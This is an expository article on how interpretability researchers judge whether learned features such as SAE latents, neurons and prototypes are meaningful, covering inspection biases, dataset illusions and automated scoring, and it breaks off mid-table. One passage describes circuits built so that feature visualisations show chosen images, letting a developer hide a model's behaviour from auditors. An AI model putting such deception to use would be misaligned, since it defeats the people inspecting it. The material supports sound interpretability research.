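# Judging whether learned features are meaningful without a formal user study

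## Learned features, artefacts and the levels of evaluation

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what models learn and why they behave as they do. Much of it relies on learned features. A learned feature is a quantity that a model, or a tool for analysing a model, has learned to compute from its input. Training produces this quantity without a label. A person or a language model then examines what the feature responds to and assigns it a meaning, such as "this unit detects legal language" or "this curve shows how risk grows with age".

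The name given to a learned feature can be wrong. Even a name that fits the displayed examples can mislead readers about the model, because whoever found the feature may have picked it out of thousands or shown only its clearest examples. An artefact is a feature, or an interpretation of one, that looks meaningful because of how someone found, selected or displayed it rather than because of what the model learned. One way to test whether a feature is meaningful is a formal user study, a controlled experiment in which recruited participants, not the researchers, perform a defined task under a fixed protocol. Researchers seldom run one and instead rely on quicker checks, each of which tests only part of what "meaningful" suggests.

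### Four learned features

A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. A researcher who finds that a topic's most probable words are "court", "judge", "appeal" and "verdict" will probably call it "law", and the thousands of less probable words rarely affect the name.

Some image classifiers use prototypes, which are representative examples or parts of them. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) list prototypes among fourteen types of explanation in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. To classify a photograph of a bird, a prototype-based classifier might compare patches of it with patches from training images and base its decision on the similarity scores, which are the learned features. If a training patch shows a red wing, its score might measure similarity in the wing's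 outline or the foliage behind it, but a reader who sees the patch assumes that the score measures wing colour.

An additive model predicts by summing functions, one for each input variable, so anyone can plot the function for age and read off its contribution. A dip in the curve at 85 may reflect a pattern among patients of that age in general, or only among the four who happened to be in the data.

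The last example is a latent, one unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers train an SAE, a second network, to reconstruct the studied model's internal activity from a few active units out of a large set. They usually treat each latent as one candidate feature. The topic, the prototype and the curve all belong to the predictive model, but a latent belongs to the analysis tool, so it may also mislead by capturing something that plays no part in the studied model's computation.

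### Why researchers look past single neurons

Many neurons in a neural network are hard to name because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading hypothesis about the cause is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes superposition as a way for a network to represent more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activity (a particular combination of neurons) instead of its own neuron. A space of *d* dimensions can have at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so the extra features must overlap and interfere with one another. The interference does little harm if each feature is active on few inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

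*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that if *n* neurons react to far more than *n* features, the average neuron must react to more than one, so some neurons must be polysemantic. The paper also describes a case in real language models. Several neurons respond to the word pair "social security", and each also responds to many other inputs, some of them perhaps more strongly. Because these other inputs differ from neuron to neuron, the neurons' combined activity stands out for "social security". Anyone who named one of these neurons from its strongest examples might never come across that word pair.

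Superposition may not fully explain what researchers see. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes it from polysemanticity and treats it as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it in small artificial networks, as proxies for real networks in which its authors suspect it occurs. Still, the hypothesis suggests a remedy. If a polysemantic network resembles a compressed version of a larger one in which every neuron represents a single concept, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes, then one can try to undo the compression.

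An SAE is such an attempt. The version that Cunningham and colleagues trained takes a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of *d* numbers, the activity at one point in a language model (*d* is 512 in the smaller of their two main models), and encodes it as

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

Here $M$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the learned parameters, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $M$ has $Rd$ rows, where the researcher chooses $R$; with $R = 2$ there are twice as many latents as dimensions. The number $c_i$ is the activation of latent *i*. The network then rebuilds the input:

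$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{T}\mathbf{c} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a row of $M$ and serves as the direction of one latent, so the reconstruction is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every $\mathbf{f}_i$, because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Other designs, such as the one given in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), use separate matrices for encoding and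 decoding.

This loss measures only how accurate the reconstruction is and how sparse the latents are. It can fall even if no person could name the latents and the studied model does nothing with their directions. It is reasonable to hope that sparse latents will also be meaningful, but this needs separate evidence.

### Six claims in one word

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. People who call a feature meaningful often suggest much more than this, and the word can imply at least six claims. Latent 556, which Cunningham and colleagues examined as a case study in one of their dictionaries, helps to separate these claims.

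1. *Its examples are coherent.* The inputs that activate the feature have something in common. Latent 556 is active mostly on apostrophes, above all where its activation is high, and the weaker activations fall on similar characters such as other punctuation.

2. *Its description is correct.* The words attached to the feature say when it is active and when it is not. "Apostrophes" fails here, although the examples are coherent, because the latent ignores some apostrophes. Two other latents respond to apostrophes in different contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't".

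3. *It reflects what the studied model learned.* An apostrophe is already distinct in the text before any model has processed it. A latent could therefore pick out apostrophes even if the language model had learned nothing, and the tidy examples would then tell us about the text and the tool.

4. *It reappears on retraining.* Researchers who repeat the training from different random starting values find the feature again. They cannot take this for granted: Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list instability across such repetitions among the failure modes of SAEs.

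5. *The model uses it.* Changing the feature's value changes the output in a way that fits its meaning. When Cunningham and colleagues removed latent 556 from the model's activity, the largest drop was in the score for "s" as the next piece of text, which is what one would expect of a feature that helps to complete "let's".

6. *It helps a person.* Someone who sees the feature or its description does a real task better, and does not merely feel better informed. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, gave 189 participants practice at choosing when to claim Social Security benefits. Some received informative explanations, others received empty ones, and a third group had none. The two groups with explanations were equally satisfied, but those with the informative kind made smaller errors on the test that followed.

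Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for another. The neurons that jointly represent "social security" may matter to the model's output even if each neuron's examples look like a jumble. A coherent feature may also go unused, since information can be present in a model's activity without affecting what the model does. The definition in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* covers coherence and, once someone has named the concept, the description, but not the other four claims.

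Older work on explanations draws a related distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Nauta and colleagues collect warnings against confusing the two. If a model has learned a nonsensical rule from flawed data, a faithful explanation will look wrong, and a reader who judges by appearance will blame the explanation for the model's mistake. Anyone who keeps or discards learned features by how sensible they look risks the same error.

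### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the usual classification of ways to test such claims. It distinguishes three levels by who takes part and what the task is.

At the application-grounded level, real users do the real task, or a shortened version of it. For a diagnostic tool, doctors make diagnoses with it and the researcher counts their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people would help with the same task. Evaluation at this level gives the most direct evidence that a feature helps someone, but it is also the most expensive.

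Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task, so lay participants can replace scarce experts. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say how the input would have to change for the output to change. Doshi-Velez and Kim place the intruder test for topic models in this category. In that test, a person looks for the item that does not belong.

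Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a formal property, such as a model's sparsity, as a proxy for interpretability. Proxy measurements are inexpensive and repeatable. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model in question, though they also allow them for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. A claim that sparser latents are easier to understand therefore depends on earlier evidence that people do understand them better, and without that evidence the proxy is only an assumption.

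Doshi-Velez and Kim's general rule is that the type of evaluation should match the claim. Among the six claims, whether a feature helps a person needs to be tested with people. Whether it reappears on retraining and whether the model uses it are questions about networks, which participants could not answer by looking at examples. Coherence and the accuracy of a description are intermediate cases, because both depend on human concepts but researchers can approximate the human judgement by computation. User studies also have biases. Nauta and colleagues cite the worry that participants favour simple explanations close to what they already expected over those that reflect the network better.

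### Checks that resemble a user study

Three common practices involve some judgement but fall short of a formal user study. The simplest is author inspection, in which researchers look at a feature's examples and report what they see. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a lot of interpretability work as relying on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". Inspection can suggest a hypothesis, but the people judging the feature also chose it and want it to be good. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, say they found their apostrophe latent by searching for features to present. This is fair practice for a case study, but it gives no basis for estimating how many latents are equally clean.

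In blind rating, authors score a set of examples without knowing whether it comes from, say, an SAE latent or an ordinary neuron. This is a good control on favouritism between methods, since raters who do not know the source cannot knowingly favour the new method. But it is poor evidence about how other people would read the features, because the raters are still a handful of specialists who know the hypothesis and have seen many features before. They may find a pattern obvious that everyone else would miss.

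A language-model judge replaces the human rater. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues borrowed from earlier work, a language model describes a latent from sample texts and then, in a separate prompt, uses that description to predict the latent's activation on other texts. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, this is a proxy evaluation without people, even though the task resembles one for human participants. Its usefulness depends on how well the judge agrees with people on the kind of feature being evaluated. Cunningham and colleagues note that such judges sometimes perform poorly on patterns that depend on the previous or next word, so a low score may reflect a weakness in the judge rather than in the latent.

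Informal checks with other people are also common. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) cites an earlier literature review in which 59% of the papers had only an informal user study, 32% had no evaluation, and 9% had a thorough evaluation with well-defined metrics.

### How rare user studies are

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 contained terms that suggest human evaluation, such as "human feedback" or "user interview". Three people scored each of the 253, set 16 aside as off topic and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the full set. Suh had expected something like 30 or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the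 team works.

The 0.7% is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed studies that papers describe only in the body. It looked for "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but "study" was not on the list, so an abstract that mentions only "a user study" does not match. Nobody read the remaining 18,001 papers for this count, and all of them were counted as having no human study. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* analyses 607 explainable AI papers that contain user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. The two collections may not cover the same literature, but 128 is very probably an undercount. Suh and colleagues anticipate this objection and note that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

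Their search also covers less of the work on learned features than the total suggests, because it requires a word like "interpretable" or "explainable" right beside "AI" or "machine learning", or the abbreviation "XAI". The title and abstract of Cunningham and colleagues' SAE paper contain neither.

Nauta and colleagues read the main text of 312 papers that introduced a new method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing, and 22% tested the method with users. Only 23% of the user studies, or roughly sixteen papers, involved domain experts. The share of papers with a user study stayed near 20% over the years, while quantitative evaluation without people became somewhat more common.

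In a newer survey, *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found user studies in 11% of the papers, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. They used a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' in 88% of 25 spot checks, so the 11% could easily be off by several points. The lower figure also doesn't prove a decline from Nauta and colleagues' 22%, because the two surveys covered different venues and selected papers differently. I would put more weight on their shared finding that a large majority of papers at the conferences where most new methods appear report no test with users. Neither count reflects the quality of the user studies that do exist.

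The evidence is even thinner for features. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features or an equivalent phrase. Forty-nine claimed to produce such features, but only 18 of those concretely defined what that meant. Only one of the 106 papers measured the interpretability of its features with a user study.

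## Inspecting examples by eye

The most common substitute for a user study is to look at examples. For a neuron or an SAE latent, researchers run the model on many inputs, record how strongly the feature responds to each one, and keep the ten or twenty with the strongest responses. Someone then reads these top-activating examples, decides what they have in common, and uses that as the feature's description.

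Researchers who study image models can also synthesise a picture that activates a unit very strongly. This method, called feature visualisation, starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. For a prototype-based classifier, they display the training-image patch closest to the prototype in the model's internal representation. In both cases, a person looks at the picture and names what it seems to show.

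Researchers need a hypothesis before they can test a feature, such as that a latent detects Arabic text, and they usually get one by looking at examples. An obvious pattern shared by the examples is also some evidence that the feature is coherent, at least on those inputs. It is not evidence for much else. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that a unit can respond to a coherent set of inputs and still fail other criteria for a single-concept unit. Even the evidence for coherence is weaker than it looks, because the feature shown may be the clearest of thousands, the examples come from the top of its activation range and usually from one dataset, and the reader expects to find a pattern.

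### What twenty examples can establish

Suppose a latent is active on 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a collection of text, and a paper shows the 20 that activate it most strongly. Suppose also that its description, "legal language", fits the top 5% (10,000 tokens) and none of the others. All 20 examples then match the description, although it is wrong for the 190,000 tokens below the top 5%. Showing the top 2,000 would not help, because those would all match too.

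A random sample of 20 firings would contain about one match on average, so the description would fail immediately. A random sample of this size can still miss smaller errors. If a description fits 90% of the firings, all 20 in a random sample will match about 12% of the time. A perfect score on 20 random firings rules out only error rates above roughly 14%, at 95% confidence. Checking only the top 20 puts no limit on the error rate across all firings, even if every one matches.

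Even very clean features have this problem. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and studied one latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. The Arabic share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Someone who read only the top examples would miss the other languages and symbols that activate it weakly.

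Bricken and colleagues defend the description "Arabic script" by arguing that strong activations change the model's predictions more and so are the most important to interpret correctly. This is reasonable for a one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output is close to proportional to its activation, but they concede that they have no conclusive argument for deeper models. They also say that many neurons that seem to respond to a single thing at high activations turn out to be polysemantic at lower ones.

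### Plausible names for the wrong causes

The practice of naming what an algorithm has found is much older than neural networks, and so is criticism of it. Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, tested the practice on data whose causes he knew. Factor analysis summarises many correlated measurements by a few underlying factors. Each measurement has a loading on each factor, a number that shows how closely the two are related. The analyst names a factor by reading the measurements with the highest loadings, much as one names a topic by reading its most probable words.

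Armstrong invented an analyst, Tom Swift, who had to classify 63 metal boxes without knowing any geometry or metallurgy. The boxes were made of nine metals, and their dimensions were random whole numbers. Swift's staff took eleven measurements of each box, including volume, weight, surface area and internal diagonal. Five of the eleven (length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound) determine the other six by addition and multiplication, so a correct analysis would have found those five.

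Swift followed standard rules and got three factors, which accounted for 90.7% of the variation in the data. He named them "compactness", "intensity" and "shortness", though he had trouble with the first. "Compactness" combined thickness, width, volume, surface area, weight and total edge length, while "intensity" combined density and cost per pound. None of the three factors is a real cause. When Armstrong added more properties, such as hardness and boiling point, the analysis returned five factors, which Swift called "impressiveness", "cohesiveness", "intensity", "transference" and "length".

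Preacher and MacCallum later answered that much depends on the analyst's choices, and urged researchers to replace the set of defaults nicknamed "Little Jiffy" with more suitable methods. Armstrong's own results partly support them. When he kept four factors instead of three, three of them corresponded to thickness, length and width, though density and cost per pound were still combined in one factor. But Swift could not have known that four factors were better than three, because he had no theory to compare them with. His three factors explained most of the variation and he could name them, even though they were wrong. A researcher is in a similar position when an SAE reconstructs a model's activity well and has latents that can be named.

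Armstrong's boxes also show how a dataset can hide the difference between two features. Surface area and volume had a correlation of 0.969, so Swift could have concluded that they measure the same thing. They are nearly interchangeable among these boxes, but a very thin box can have the same surface area as a cube and far less volume.

### When the meaning changes with the dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar failure in BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among a set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they were about someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.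 Researchers who each saw only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron quite different names.

To find out how common this is, the team took 624,712 sentences from four collections and showed annotators sets of ten. Each set contained the top-activating sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all 768 neurons), or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which collection it came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

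| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The most damaging result is that the top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons, even though nobody would expect an arbitrary mixture of neurons to stand for a concept. The last row also shows the risk of inspecting features while working alone. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the random sets, but at least one of them saw a pattern in 15 of the 29. Annotators also varied a great deal in how many patterns they reported. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

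Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations. Sentences with similar content lie close together, and each of the four collections occupies its own region. The sentences farthest out in any direction therefore tend to be similar, whether or not the direction means anything. In another collection, the sentences farthest out in the same direction form a different group. In the Quora data, the most distant 1% of sentences also filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, but the illusion remained when the team removed them.

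The paper reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. This figure needs some caution because the published results divide the 25 neurons among the collections (5, 8, 6 and 6), which leaves it unclear how many neurons the annotators judged on more than one. The paper's automatic analysis is more reliable. Within a single collection, the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, but only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four. So BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning, but most of the regularities found in one collection do not carry over to the others.

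Later researchers have applied part of this lesson. Bricken and colleagues ask that a feature's description make sense on a diverse dataset, if necessary with unusual examples written to test it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is less likely for neurons that help predict one particular next token, because they do the same thing in any text. Its top examples for each such neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large and varied text collection. The paper did not examine these neurons at lower activations, so it answers the objection about datasets but not the one about top examples. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) found that current methods for describing features still assume each neuron encodes one concept. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, they object to this assumption and propose a framework that allows several concepts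 per neuron.

### Images made to excite a feature

Feature visualisation seems to avoid the problem of datasets because the program can search all possible images instead of a fixed collection. However, the resulting image may look nothing like the network's inputs in normal use. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used this difference to make visualisations show whatever they chose.

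Researchers added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an image classifier from 2015. For example, one unit in the network might respond to feathers and another to doughnuts. A separate classifier checks whether the input is a natural photograph or a synthetic visualisation, which is easy because visualisations begin as noise and never look natural. A new unit then copies the output of the feather unit for photographs and of the doughnut unit for visualisations. The new unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

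Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, which let them shuffle all the visualisations or replace them with a picture of the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method and network, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer almost identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Somebody has to build such circuits deliberately, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this may rarely be a realistic threat. It would matter to an outside auditor inspecting a model that its developer wants to disguise. Their experiment on the original Inception-V1, with no added circuit, is more relevant to ordinary research. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They measured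 this similarity in each layer, on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, so in those layers a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as photographs of aeroplanes or pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

This experiment covers one network, one visualisation method and the units of the last layer. The paper's mathematical argument is more general. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's activation on image $x$, with lowest value $f_{\min}$ and highest value $f_{\max}$. A perfect visualisation gives both of these values and an image that produces each. Someone who ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint will be wrong by at most

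$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Geirhos and colleagues prove that if all we know about $f$ is that it comes from a neural network, no way of reading the visualisation can guarantee an error below half the range. For any unit, there is another with exactly the same visualisation on which the reader's prediction is off by at least that much. We cannot even be sure whether the value for a new image will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. Stronger assumptions about $f$ help little, and only two extremely simple types of function in the paper's overview allow reliable prediction.

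These worst-case results show that a visualisation guarantees nothing about the rest of a unit's behaviour, though it could still often be a good clue. The same reasoning applies to top-activating examples, which maximise a unit's activation over a dataset instead of over all images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always together with natural examples. They add that other researchers have found ways to manipulate natural examples as well.

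### Prototypes and what people see as similar

A prototype-based classifier seems safer, because the prototype is part of the model and the patch on display comes from a real photograph. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this on ProtoPNet, a well-known classifier of the kind. ProtoPNet represents each patch of an image as a vector $\mathbf{z}$ and compares it with a learned prototype vector $\mathbf{p}$. The similarity score is

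$$s(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{p}) = \log \frac{\lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p} \rVert_2 + 1}{\lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p} \rVert_2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. The score rises as the two vectors get closer. Near the end of training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so that there is always a real patch to show. A user then sees that patch beside the matching part of the new image and reads the pair as "this looks like that".

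The reading is correct only if the model's similarity scores match what the user sees as similar. But the score measures distance between vectors that a deep network computes, and the formula doesn't tie that distance to what people see. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on photographs of 200 bird species and looked for cases where the score was high but people would see little similarity, and for the reverse.

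In one experiment, researchers took a correctly classified photograph in which the model had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head of the bird. They then added noise too faint for a person to notice, computed to move the match elsewhere. The model now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, often with a very high similarity score. On 200 test images, the attack succeeded for 99.5% with one version of the network and 93.0% with another. An image counted as a success if the match for any one of its five strongest prototypes moved, which favours the attack. Training the models to resist such noise cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

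The other experiment is more worrying, because few users will encounter noise designed to mislead them. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if data came from two sources, and trained new models on the mixture. The compression is hard to see. When they gave the models uncompressed versions of the test photographs, similarity scores for the same bird parts dropped sharply, and accuracy fell from 80–82% to 45–50%. The models had learned to rely on traces of compression, although the displayed prototypes showed pieces of birds.

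An easier remedy for this problem was to compress training images of all species at random. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs then returned to 76 to 78%, and the similarity scores became steadier, though not entirely stable. But this remedy requires someone to suspect compression beforehand, and nothing in the prototypes would have given them reason to. Hoffmann and colleagues expect the danger to be greater in medical imaging, where people are worse at noticing a nonsensical match than in bird photographs.

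### How to inspect more carefully

None of this makes inspection useless. Several inexpensive changes make it harder for an artefact to pass.

Teams should choose the features they inspect at random. If a team searches 4,000 latents and presents six, readers learn only that at least six are easy to interpret. A random sample of 50 lets readers estimate the share that are, if the team also reports what it excluded before sampling. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) observes that all the methods it reviewed cover only the most salient neurons, so their results are weak evidence about the rest. Bricken and colleagues say they chose their detailed case studies, including the Arabic latent, because these were easy to analyse. For their broader analysis, they report excluding 168 latents that never fired and 292 that fired extremely rarely, out of 4,096.

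The examples should come from the whole range of activation, divided into either equal intervals or deciles. Equal intervals split the range from zero to the maximum into bands of the same width, while deciles split the firings into ten groups of the same size. Suppose that 180,000 of the 200,000 firings in the earlier example fall into the lowest of eleven equal bands. A display with the same number of examples from each band would draw only one-eleventh of its examples from those firings, whereas a display using deciles would draw nine-tenths. Deciles are better for estimating how often a description is right, and equal bands are better for seeing how the meaning changes with strength. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post about a later Anthropic study, criticises the use of equal bands and suggests printing the share of firings beside each one, which would take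 almost no work.

Inspectors should also look for counterexamples, both inputs that activate the feature without fitting its description and inputs that fit the description without activating the feature. A list of top-activating examples never includes the second kind. EleutherAI, a research group that scores descriptions automatically, draws active examples from the deciles and adds twenty random inactive ones, and a person could do the same. Bricken and colleagues found that their Arabic latent did not activate on several occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", where another latent fired instead. "Arabic script" therefore overstates what this one latent covers. Even a careful search that finds no exceptions cannot prove that there are none. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported neurons that seemed to respond to a single concept, but said that conclusive statements about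 this were not methodologically feasible.

Armstrong advised writing down, before looking at the results, how many factors to expect and which combinations would be reasonable or unreasonable. For learned features, the nearest equivalent is a rubric, written in advance, that defines what counts as a match and when the rater must stop looking and record "no pattern". The rating should also be blind, with some randomly drawn examples mixed in. Bolukbasi and colleagues needed their random sentences to measure how often annotators see a pattern in sentences that nobody selected.

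### The blind rating in *Towards Monosemanticity*

Bricken and colleagues took most of these precautions when they tested whether SAE latents are easier to interpret than neurons. Two of the co-authors, Nick Turner and Adam Jermyn, wrote the rubric. Jermyn then scored a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The team divided each activation range into eleven equal intervals and sampled from all of them because it thought its earlier work had relied too much on top examples.

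For each item, Jermyn first formed an interpretation from the activating examples and from the tokens that the feature promotes, meaning those it makes more likely to come next. He then gave a score out of 14: up to 3 points for his confidence in the interpretation, up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it, up to 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted it, and up to 3 for how specific it was. If some promoted tokens did not fit, he could give one point back when they were clearly weaker than those that did.

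He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median latent interval scored 12. Intervals with stronger activations fit the interpretations better than those with weaker ones, and Bricken and colleagues accept that this may indicate that some latents are slightly off target.

A gap between 0 and 12 is too large for small biases to explain, and it is good evidence that this model's latents looked far more coherent to an expert than its neurons did. The evidence that the typical latent is interpretable in absolute terms is weaker. It comes from one person, who helped write the rubric and develop the method, and nobody measured whether a second rater would agree. That is a serious omission, given how much the BERT annotators differed. The blinding was probably imperfect too. Neurons in this model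 often respond to odd mixtures (one combines academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text), so someone who has seen many of them could guess which items were neurons. The team had also used its own impression of whether features seemed interpretable to guide the SAE's development, so a high score partly reflects what the team had been selecting for.

Jermyn's task differed from that of a user study. He judged how well an interpretation fitted the same examples he had derived it from. He did not have to predict the latent's activity on new text or use the description to accomplish anything, so his judgements could not be checked against a correct answer. High scores also would not show that the latents reflect what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that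 common automatic measures of interpretability often fail to separate trained models from randomly initialised ones.

Rating features by hand is slow. Bricken and colleagues call their procedure labour-intensive and their sample small. The largest SAE they trained on their one-layer model had 131,072 latents. At that scale, researchers use language models to describe the latents and score the descriptions, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

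## Scoring written descriptions with a language model

In automated scoring, which Cunningham and colleagues used for their latents, language models do both jobs that Jermyn did by hand. One model, the explainer, describes a feature from some of the excerpts where it is active. A judge then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in excerpts the explainer did not see. The automated interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the real activations.

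A high score is better evidence for a description than the impression of someone who has read the top examples, because the judge's predictions can turn out wrong. How much better depends largely on which excerpts the judge has to classify.

### From examples to a description

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this pipeline in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), they ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest single-token activations and the neuron's activation pattern. GPT-4 therefore had the same narrow sample as a person who reads top-activating examples.

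Paulo and colleagues adapted the pipeline to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They collected activations over 10 million tokens and showed the explainer 40 active excerpts per latent, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked. They also compared ways of choosing the excerpts, scoring each description by the share of new excerpts that the judge classified correctly. For one latent, the top-activating excerpts led to a description about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 74%. Sampling from the whole activation range added "buff" and "Buffy" to the description and raised the score to 93%. For another latent, the top excerpts led to a description about food and leftovers that scored 89%, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 54%.

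Descriptions written from top examples alone scored lower on average. But the food latent shows that a description can score low because of an unlucky sample or a weak explainer, even when the feature has a clear meaning.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues scored their descriptions by simulation. The judge reads a description and predicts an activation $s_t$ for every token $t$ in a set of excerpts. The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the real activations $a_t$:

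$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should first of all separate active from inactive text, because a latent's activation is zero almost everywhere. They proposed two simpler tasks. In detection, the judge sees a whole excerpt and says whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the excerpt has some tokens marked, and the judge says whether the marked tokens fit the description. The marks fall on truly active tokens in some excerpts and on other tokens in the rest. Both scores are the share of correct answers:

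$$\text{score} = \frac{H + C}{N}$$

where $H$ is the number of active (or correctly marked) excerpts that the judge accepts, $C$ is the number of inactive (or wrongly marked) excerpts that it rejects, and $N$ is the total.

To compare the scores with human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate on a four-point scale how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 excerpts. They estimated the costs below for 100 excerpts per latent, with the open-weight model Llama 70B as the judge.

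| Score | The judge's task | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation of every token | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Detection | Say whether the feature is active in the excerpt | 0.59 | $588 |
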